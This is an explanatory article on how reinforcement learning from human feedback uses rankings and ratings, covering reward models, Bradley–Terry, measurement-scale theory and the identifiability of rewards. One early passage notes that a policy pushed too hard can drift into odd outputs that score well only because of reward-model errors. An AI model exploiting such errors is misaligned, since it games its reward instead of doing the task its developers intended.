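# Combining rankings and ratings from human feedback in reinforcement learning

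## What are ordinal and cardinal feedback, and how does a system learn from each?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system acts, a reward function returns a number, and training makes the actions that brought high numbers more likely. For many tasks, though, nobody can write a reward function in advance. A programmer can count the points in a video game but has no formula for a helpful answer to a medical question. People can still tell a good answer from a bad one, so RLHF uses their judgements in place of a formula.

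A person may judge outputs by putting them in order ("this answer is better than that one") or by giving them numbers ("four stars out of five"). A system can learn from either kind of judgement, or from both at once.

### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, until it can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each output a number. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that get high numbers from the reward model. In this last step, the language model is usually called the policy, meaning the rule that chooses outputs.

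A reward model is needed because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score. In its experiments, human judges saw less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and the reward model supplied rewards for the rest. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward modelling" more broadly, to mean turning any descriptive goal or standard into a statistical model of reward.

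A reward model is an estimate and has errors. If training pushes the policy towards high scores without limit, the policy can drift into odd outputs that score well only because of those errors. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give, training looks for the policy π that maximises

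average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. π₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and the positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, and averaging over prompts lets a gain on one prompt offset a loss on another. The sizes of the rewards therefore matter at this step, whatever kind of feedback was used to train the reward model.

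### Ordinal or cardinal, absolute or comparative

People who work on RLHF often speak of one choice, between rankings and ratings. That runs two distinctions together.

Feedback is ordinal if only the order of the items can be used, and cardinal if numerical differences are also meaningful, so that sizes of improvement can be compared and averaged. Suppose two raters use a five-step scale numbered 1 to 5. Answer A gets 3 and 3, and answer B gets 1 and 4, so A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the same five steps are numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, the raters' judgments don't change, but B's average rises to 3.5, above A's 3. If the ratings are only ordinal, neither average is meaningful. Comparing the original averages assumes that the steps are evenly spaced in quality, which the ratings themselves do not establish.

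The other distinction is how many items the person looks at, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call arity in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Absolute feedback is about one item by itself, and comparative feedback is about two or more items relative to each other. They note that an absolute judgement has no built-in reference point, so the person has to work to stay consistent from one item to the next. In a comparison, the other item is the reference point.

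The two distinctions cross, which gives four kinds of feedback:

| | Only the order counts (ordinal) | Differences count (cardinal) |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time (absolute) | A star rating used only to sort answers | A rating used as a number |
| Items against each other (comparative) | "A is better than B", or a ranking | The sum of money a person would pay to replace B with A |

Researchers often use only the order of star ratings. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reuses a dataset in which annotators had judged responses individually, and turns each annotator's judgements into a vote for one of two responses. Under a rule like this, someone who rated the two responses 5 and 2 casts the same vote as someone who rated them 4 and 3. Lambert describes a similar method that pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

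Using ratings as numbers is the older practice in this field. In TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person scored an agent's actions as the agent performed them, and the system learned to predict the scores. Anyone who averages star ratings across annotators also assumes that ratings can be used as numbers, usually without saying so.

The plain comparison needs little explanation. The money case is rarer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labellers what they would pay to swap one response for another, on more than 25,000 pairs. The attraction of money is that a five-dollar improvement is worth five one-dollar improvements, whereas nobody thinks a five-star answer is exactly five times as good as a one-star answer. (The sums were stated, and no labeller actually paid.)

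Strength labels, which are graded comparisons such as "slightly better" or "much better", are hard to classify as ordinal or cardinal. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Labelling software stores the answer as a single integer, so in the data file a strength label looks just like a star rating. Most teams then discard the grade and keep only which response won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) keeps the grades but treats them as ordered categories, which is an ordinal reading. Subtracting one grade from another would be a cardinal reading of the same integers. The classification depends on how someone uses the number and whether the assumption behind that use is true.

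### Learning from ratings

To fit a reward model, engineers choose a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's outputs match the human judgements, and adjust the model to make the loss small. For ratings the standard choice is squared error:

rating loss = (1/N) Σ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − sᵢ)²

N is the number of ratings, and Σ sums over all of them. For the i-th rating, xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the response, sᵢ is the person's score and r(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the reward model's score.

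Suppose three people rate the same answer 3, 4 and 5. If the model outputs 5, the squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, which average about 1.67. If it outputs 4, they are 1, 0 and 1, which average about 0.67. No other output does better, because the average squared error is smallest at the mean of the ratings. Fitting this loss amounts to averaging ratings, which makes sense only if the steps of the scale are evenly spaced, so the loss is suited to cardinal feedback. The reward model also uses the raters' scale, so an output of 4 means four stars.

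Whitfill and Slocum apply the same idea to sums of money. If a person would pay w to get response y′ instead of response y, the loss is (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)². Rewards are therefore measured in dollars, but their zero point is arbitrary because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

### Learning from comparisons

A plain comparison such as "A beat B" contains no number to predict, so learning a reward from it requires a model of how people choose. In the usual model, each response has a latent utility, an unobserved quality that people perceive with some noise. The noise often determines the choice when two responses have similar utilities, but rarely when their utilities are far apart.

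The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this exact. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). RLHF practitioners write the strength as e to the power of the utility r, and the formula then simplifies to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For a utility gap of 1, it gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so people should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

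As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, so utilities of 1 and 0 fit them exactly as well as utilities of 101 and 100. Unlike a rating of "four stars", a single score from a reward model trained on comparisons therefore has no meaning by itself.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices people actually made:

comparison loss = −(1/M) Σ log σ(r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) − r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻))

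M is the number of comparisons. For comparison j, xⱼ is the prompt, yⱼ⁺ is the response the person chose and yⱼ⁻ is the one they rejected. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is −log 0.731, or about 0.31; if it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is −log 0.269, or about 1.31. Training widens the gap in favour of the chosen response. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and only 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

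Kaufmann and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model results if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses Gaussian noise instead, so the probability of preferring A is the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at the utility gap divided by the spread of the noise. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best item from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of choosing an item at each step is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility.

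Many teams skip the ranking model and split each ranking into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore averaged over all the pairs from a prompt and counted them as one group.

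### Why comparisons became the usual choice

Much of current practice goes back to the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds. The experiments used comparisons mainly because, according to the paper, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

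The team also compared a reward model trained on comparisons with one trained, by squared error, to predict the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better. The scores in this test came from the simulator and no human rater was involved, so the result is evidence about what a neural network fits easily. The claim about human consistency rests on the team's experience collecting labels.

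Work on language models adopted the method from 2019 onwards, including its use of comparisons. Lambert reports that the common practice is still to train on rankings, with ratings often kept as side information.

### Data of both kinds

That side information is now plentiful. On an early Anthropic labelling screen, labellers chose between two answers and could also rate the whole conversation. Other projects deliberately collect both kinds of feedback. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs, producing 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

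With both kinds in hand, the obvious move is to fit one reward model to everything:

total loss = rating loss + λ · comparison loss

where λ is a weight that the engineer picks. Any computer will minimise this sum. But the same function r appears in both terms, and the two terms measure it in different units. Suppose that two answers are one star apart, and that people choose the better one 90% of the time. The rating loss is smallest when the gap in r is 1. The comparison loss is smallest when the gap is about 2.2, since σ(2.2) is about 0.9. No single r satisfies both, and the fitted model will settle on some compromise that depends on λ and on how much data of each kind there happens to be.

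The common-scale assumption is that ratings and comparisons reflect the same latent utility, and that the unit of one can be converted into the unit of the other. If one star equaled 2.2 units of utility everywhere on the scale, for example, a single conversion factor would be enough. The assumption may fail because the steps of the rating scale are uneven. It may also fail because people attend to different things in the two tasks, such as accuracy when rating and style when comparing, in which case no conversion factor will help. Some ways of combining the two kinds of feedback only require that both agree on which answer is better.

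## What must be true of judgements before they can serve as reward?

Training maximises average reward, so human judgements can serve as reward only if their averages are meaningful. Psychologists developed much of the theory of when they are, and the loudness of sounds was an early test case.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years, mainly about what "measurement" means, and finished as divided as they had begun. Their test case was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a sound seems. The sceptics argued from physics that numbers for weight add up because two weights in one pan weigh as much as the sum of the two, but that nobody can combine two sensations in this way.

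Stevens, one of the designers of the sone scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He counted any assignment of numbers by rule as measurement, and sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and can be swapped freely. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that preserves order, even if it stretches the gaps unevenly. On an interval scale equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the only allowed changes have the form x′ = ax + b with a > 0, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the unit can change.

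Stevens allowed a statistic on a given kind of scale only if it keeps its meaning under every change to the numbers that the scale permits. The item at the median stays there under any change that preserves order, but the item at the mean stays there only under changes of the form ax + b.

### What an average of ratings assumes

Renumbering the grades can reverse the choice between two policies, just as it earlier reversed the order of two answers' averages. On the same two prompts, policy A's answers earn ratings of 5 and 2 and policy B's earn 3 and 3, so A has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Renumbering the five grades as 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 puts B ahead, 6 to 4.5.

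Write v(g) for what grade g is really worth. Policy A is better on average exactly when v(5) + v(2) > 2v(3), which rearranges to

v(5) − v(3) > v(3) − v(2)

Averaging these grades makes sense only if the rise from grade 3 to grade 5 is worth more than the rise from 2 to 3. That is probably false if grade 2 means "contains a dangerous error" and the grades above it differ only in polish, and the order of the grades alone can't establish it either way. Expected reward is also an average, weighted by probability, so it is meaningful only on an interval scale.

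Stevens did not insist on his own rule. He wrote that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and, strictly speaking, should not be averaged, but that averaging them often led to fruitful results and banning it would serve no good purpose. The averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are uneven. In the example, A keeps its lead unless the step from 2 to 3 is worth more than the next two steps together, so mild unevenness does not change the order. This supports averaging star ratings, but only if the steps between grades are even enough, which somebody has to check.

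Many statisticians rejected the rule itself. In a 1953 parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, football players complain that a machine has given them low shirt numbers, and a statistician tests the complaint by averaging the numbers. Shirt numbers are Stevens's own example of a nominal scale, yet their average is the right evidence on whether the machine was fair. Forty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software were building Stevens's types into their programs without answering the classical criticisms or considering decades of work in data analysis.

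Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the exchange over Stevens's rules a "tortured discussion" and trace much of it to confusion about what the numbers are for. They propose translating a hypothesis back into a statement about the things measured, then checking whether it stays true or false under every permissible change of scale. Lord's statistician had a hypothesis about the numbers themselves, so the scale type did not matter. The claim that policy A will collect more stars than policy B is also about numbers, and anyone can test it by comparing means. But developers who train on ratings usually want policy A to give better answers on average, which is a claim about quality. To test that claim with mean ratings, each step on the rating scale must represent the same difference in quality.

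### Representation and uniqueness

Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers, which leaves open how to tell whether a scale is an interval scale. A later school held that the rule needs evidence to support it. Its main work is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement* (1971–1990), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky.

The method starts with judgements that have no numbers attached. A representation theorem shows that if the judgements satisfy certain axioms, some of which can be tested directly, then some assignment of numbers mirrors them. A uniqueness theorem then identifies every other assignment that mirrors them equally well. The scale type is what all these assignments have in common, so it can be proved instead of merely declared, as Stevens had to do.

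Numbers can represent a person's ranking of a finite set of answers if the judgements satisfy two axioms. The judgements must be connected, meaning that for any two answers the person ranks one at least as high as the other, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, so no numbers can represent those preferences. When both axioms hold, the scale is ordinal, meaning that any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers represents the ranking equally well.

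Luce and Suppes report theorems by Louis Narens and Theodore Alper showing that no scale type lies between ordinal and interval for scales that run over the whole number line and have no special points. To justify averaging, people therefore have to provide judgements that go beyond order, and theorists have found three kinds that are enough.

### Choices between lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from choices under risk, without asking people to name numbers. Suppose a person prefers answer A to B and B to C. An experimenter offers a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, then adjusts p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.8, and the utilities of C and A are set to 0 and 1, then B has a utility of 0.8. The step from C to B is therefore four times the step from B to A.

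This works only if preferences are connected, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity ensures that a balancing probability such as 0.8 exists. Independence means that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, so it is an interval scale. Averaging the utilities needs no further justification, because they are constructed so that their averages predict the choices.

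Whitfill and Slocum carry the theorem over to language models. A policy assigns a lottery over responses to each prompt, which has the same mathematical form as an act in decision theory, where the outcome depends on an uncertain state of the world. If a developer's preferences over whole policies satisfy the axioms, there is a reward r(x, y) such that the developer always prefers the policy with the higher total of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over prompts and responses. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences exactly when

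r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The constant b can differ between prompts, but the unit a must be the same for all of them, because it determines how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another.

The axioms exclude some reasonable preferences, including preferences for consistency between prompts. Suppose a developer wants a model to use British spelling in every answer or American spelling in every answer, and does not care which. With two prompts, "both British" and "both American" must each rank above a mixture. No reward r that adds up over prompts can represent this preference, because r gives the second answer a fixed score for each spelling, while the better spelling for the second answer depends on the spelling of the first.

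The other, practical difficulty is that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots is preferable overall, as Whitfill and Slocum remark. Almost no RLHF data consists of choices between lotteries, so this theorem serves mainly to define what a correct reward would be.

### Judged differences

A more direct method is to ask whether one gap is larger than another, such as whether the improvement from B to A is larger than the improvement from D to C. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) gives axioms under which such judgements produce a scale that is unique up to a linear transformation.

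The central axiom requires gaps between answers to add. Suppose A's lead over B is at least as large as A′'s lead over B′, and B's lead over C is at least as large as B′'s lead over C′. Then A's lead over C must be at least as large as A′'s lead over C′. The resulting scale is imprecise when there are few answers and becomes more precise as more answers fill the gaps. If there are only three answers, and A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C, we know only that B lies in the lower half of the range between C and A.

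Strength labels are a coarse version of these judgements because they sort gaps into size classes. Subtracting or averaging the labels is valid only if the classes obey the adding rule, and a team with enough overlapping pairs could check its own data for violations.

Ordinalist economists accept only ordinal utility functions, so they give little weight to a bare report of how much someone prefers one option to another. Mongin and Baccelli, in *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility*, describe Suppes as taking an intermediate position, in which utility represents differences in preference but still has an empirical link to choices. One way to build such a link is to ask what someone would pay to swap one response for another. As Whitfill and Slocum state, this method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar counts the same to the person paying.

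### Choice frequencies

Comparisons in RLHF rest on a third source of evidence, the inconsistency of people's choices. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and C over D 70% of the time, it is natural to conclude that A's lead over B is the larger one. Gustav Fechner measured sensation in a similar way in the nineteenth century, by counting just noticeable differences. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, turn the idea into a definition. With P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b, a function u is a utility function if

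P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The inequality on the right rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d) must also hold. Davidson and Marschak call this necessary condition the quadruple condition. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, proved that a utility function exists if the choices also satisfy two continuity conditions. First, if b beats a with probability at least q and c beats a with probability at most q, then some option d must beat a with probability exactly q. Second, P(x, z) must depend continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z). The resulting scale is unique up to a linear transformation, and the theorem doesn't assume a particular curve linking utility gaps to choice frequencies.

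Random utility models, in which each choice reflects utility plus random noise, do assume a curve, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes the logistic one, which is a much stricter requirement. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. The odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If A beats B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time (9 to 1). If A beats C only 80% of the time, no Bradley–Terry scores fit, although a utility function in Davidson and Marschak's weaker sense still exists for these three responses.

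Training on such data still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. A team can therefore change the scores by collecting more comparisons of A with C and fewer of A with B, even if no one's preferences change.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, it measures quality in units of the labellers' choice noise. Suppose a group of labellers picks A over B 75% of the time, which gives a gap of about 1.1. A more careful group that sees the same difference in quality but has half the noise picks A 90% of the time, which gives a gap of about 2.2. Noise may also vary with the subject, for instance if people find arithmetic easier to judge than poetry, and then one unit of reward stands for different amounts of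 quality on different prompts.

When everyone prefers the same option, the frequency of their choices also doesn't show how much better they think it is. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage of psychophysics, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Everyone takes six cents over five cents, and everyone takes $50,000 over nothing, so judging by frequencies alone, the two gaps are equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". Whitfill and Slocum give a similar example for language models. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so the reward model has to infer the frequency for each pair from similar pairs.

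How often people prefer one answer to another measures how easily they can tell the two apart. Whether it also reflects how much the difference matters is an empirical question, and these examples suggest that it often doesn't when nearly everyone prefers the same answer.

### Which changes of reward leave the best policy unchanged

A scale that is unique only up to some transformation is good enough if the transformation doesn't affect training. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build a general method on this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group reward functions in two ways. The first puts functions together if they cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data of a given kind. The second puts functions together if they give the same result for a given use, such as finding the best policy. The data is sufficient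 for that use if every group of the first kind fits inside a group of the second.

Take the plain one-step case, where a prompt arrives, the policy gives one response, and nothing penalises drift from the starting model. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's average by that number, so the winner stays the same. Adding a constant b(x) that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to every policy's average, because every policy faces the same prompts. Together these are the changes in Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem, and they are harmless whatever set of policies the developer has to choose from. (If a policy could give the ideal response to every prompt independently, order within each prompt would be enough to find the best one. Real models have to make trade-offs.)

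The prompt-only constant is a special case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in tasks with many steps. If the task ends after one step, Φ(s′) is zero, which leaves −Φ(s), a constant that depends only on the prompt.

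A drift penalty removes some of this freedom. The policy that maximises average reward minus τ times the divergence from π₀ is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

A prompt-only constant still cancels, because it multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor, but a change of unit alters the trained policy. If the starting model gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and τ = 1, the trained policy gives the better one 73% of the time. Tripling all rewards raises this to 95%. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and some changes that leave expected reward the same, and these do not include rescaling.

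In practice, engineers tune τ by trial, so an unknown overall unit of reward does little harm. A unit that varies from prompt to prompt is worse, because the same τ then constrains the policy strongly on some prompts and weakly on others.

### One latent utility, two scales

Suppose a developer has both ratings and comparisons, and both put the answers in the same order. Luce and Suppes discuss the general problem of two numerical scales for one attribute. If both scales preserve the same order, some strictly increasing function F converts one into the other, but saying more about F requires a further assumption about how the two kinds of judgement are related. Physics often has such an assumption. For mass and volume, a testable law about combining volumes implies that F is a power function, which is why density is a simple ratio.

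For ratings and comparisons, the common-scale assumption serves as that law. Under this assumption, the average rating of a response with latent utility u equals a · u + b, the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in that same u, and a and b are the same for every prompt and across the whole scale. Then F is a straight line, a converts noise units into stars, and a developer can fit a single reward to all the data, as several statistical models do. The weaker assumption is only that ratings rise with u and that comparisons favour the response with the higher u. Both signals then give the same order, and F can be any increasing function.

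These assumptions remain distinct even if each scale is shown to be cardinal. In Luce's theory of gambling, a person's choices among gambles give one utility scale, U, and how the same person values receiving two things at once gives another, V. Both scales are cardinal and give the same order, but in general they are related by V = −κ ln(1 − δU), where κ and δ are constants. This relation is nonlinear unless δ is zero, so a difference that is twice as large as another on U may not be twice as large on V.

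Old experiments on absolute identification also suggest that the noise changes with the task. In these experiments, people hear one tone from a set that differs in loudness and say which tone it was. Luce and Suppes report that when researchers fit Thurstone's model to the answers, the spread of the noise around a tone is about three times as large with seven possible tones as with two. Rating answer quality is a different task, but if its noise also depends on the range of alternatives people have in mind, a developer cannot simply use the noise from a two-way comparison as the unit for a rating scale that runs from terrible to excellent.

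The common-scale assumption lets a developer learn more from ratings and comparisons together than from either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources narrows the set of possible rewards whenever each source rules out rewards that the other allows. Interval ratings leave the reward's unit and zero point undetermined. Bradley–Terry comparisons with noise of known size fix the unit but leave a separate zero point undetermined for each prompt. With both sources, only a single zero point for the whole reward remains undetermined, so a developer can compare the level of answers across prompts in units of choice noise. The theorem assumes that both sources reflect the same reward, and Skalse and colleagues caution that real data seldom follows the assumed process exactly.

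Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons can determine more than perfect ones. If a person always picks the better answer, their choices reveal only the order of the answers, but if they make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of those errors also reveals how far apart the answers are. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information.

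For one-step tasks, with unlimited data and with comparisons only between responses to the same prompt, the four basic kinds of feedback compare as follows:

| Feedback | What it determines | What it leaves open | Does it show which policy has the higher average reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only ratings | The order of all responses, including responses to different prompts | Any increasing change of the whole scale | Only if one policy wins under every such change |
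| Interval ratings | The relative sizes of all differences | One unit and one zero | Yes |
| Deterministic comparisons | The order of responses within each prompt | A different increasing change for each prompt | Only if one policy wins under all such changes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons | Differences within each prompt, in units of choice noise | A separate zero for each prompt, and the unit if the size of the noise is unknown | Yes, if the noise has the same size on every prompt |

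## Can comparisons alone reveal what should be optimised?

A developer wants the best model, but labellers compare answers to one prompt at a time. Whitfill and Slocum argue that no number of these comparisons is enough to determine which model is best.

### Preferences over models and over answers

The argument starts from the developer's preferences over whole models, which determine preferences over answers. An answer y to a prompt is better than y′ if the developer would consider any model improved by swapping y′ for y. But preferences over answers don't determine preferences over models, because they don't show how much each improvement matters.

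Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error on a medical prompt, model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, and the models are otherwise the same. B wins two comparisons and A wins one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

The theorem generalises the example. Take any number of comparisons, each recording only which of two answers to a prompt is better. No algorithm that sees only this data picks the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set. (A model is feasible if training can reach it, given the size of the network and the limit on drift from the starting model.)

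The proof shows that comparisons don't always identify which model a developer prefers. Suppose training can reach only two models. Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but the first cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the second cares more about the second prompt and prefers model 2. Both would produce the same comparisons, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they like less. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

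This is a worst-case result, and it matters in practice only if training has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. To check whether it does, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. A mislabelled pair can also make the loss rise, so the 27% is only a rough guide to how often training makes this trade-off.

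### What choice frequencies add

The proof assumes that labellers always report the better answer, so the theorem does not cover labellers who make mistakes. Real labellers do, and under the Bradley–Terry model they make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger. The two developers in the proof would then produce different data. In the medical example, labellers would choose the better style about 55% of the time and the medical correction almost always, so an algorithm could infer that the correction matters more.

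*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of this reply. The comparison loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities match the true ones, so training pushes the gaps between scores towards the right size. Neural networks also tend to give similar answers similar scores, which lets them pool evidence from many pairs with one label each. In tests with simulated labellers whose true utilities were known, the gaps learned by ordinary Bradley–Terry training correlated in size with the true gaps. This held even when the labellers never made a mistake, so the information about size must have come from how the network generalises across pairs.

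Comparisons can therefore reveal something about magnitude, but they barely distinguish one large gap from another. At a gap of 5, labellers choose the worse answer about once in 150 tries, and at a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. Distinguishing these gaps by frequency alone would take several hundred labels on the same pair, and most datasets have one. With a single label per pair, a flexible enough model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap without limit. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that smoothness keeps the gaps finite. The learned value of the medical correction then depends partly on the network's design.

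Generalisation also has limits. If a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, it provides no basis for comparing the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley–Terry training and DPO identify reward differences only where the data contain comparisons, and that the result measures welfare only if there is a separate reason to interpret it that way. The missing zero point between poems and code does no harm, but the unit is a more serious problem.

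### Is choice noise a constant unit?

Bradley–Terry rewards can weigh a medical correction against a stylistic one only if the choice noise is the same on both prompts. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models what happens when it isn't. For each pair, the log odds of choosing one answer over the other are

log odds = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the labeller would find after careful thought, β is how much attention the labeller gives the pair, and η is a default pull, such as a liking for confident answers. With no default pull, an even split can mean that the answers are equally good (Δ is near zero) or that labellers missed the difference (β is near zero). Xing calls these "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A subtle medical error would be hard because hidden, and Bradley–Terry training would treat it as unimportant.

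More comparisons can't separate utility from attention. Even if η is zero, any set of utilities that agrees with the majority on every pair fits the data exactly when each pair's attention level β equals its log odds divided by its utility gap. So if attention can vary freely from pair to pair, choice frequencies reveal only the order of the answers, which is all that the theorem allowed. Attention that is the same for every pair is harmless because it only rescales the utilities.

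When attention varies, Bradley–Terry training can even get the order wrong. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, and each pair appears equally often in the dataset. A wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted model ranks B first because B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's.

Xing looked for signs of varying attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Varying attention would generally break the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the part of the data that broke this rule made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling error alone (p = 0.008). The departure is probably real but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could cause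 it even if attention did not vary.

This test also can't detect the variation that matters most for trade-offs between prompts. If labellers are careful with every pair of poems and careless with every pair of medical answers, the comparisons on each prompt can still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even though the learned reward gaps between medical answers will be too small.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, reach a related result for a model in which each response has its own average utility and noise level. Multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Since both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, this multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, so the data contain no common unit of utility across prompts.

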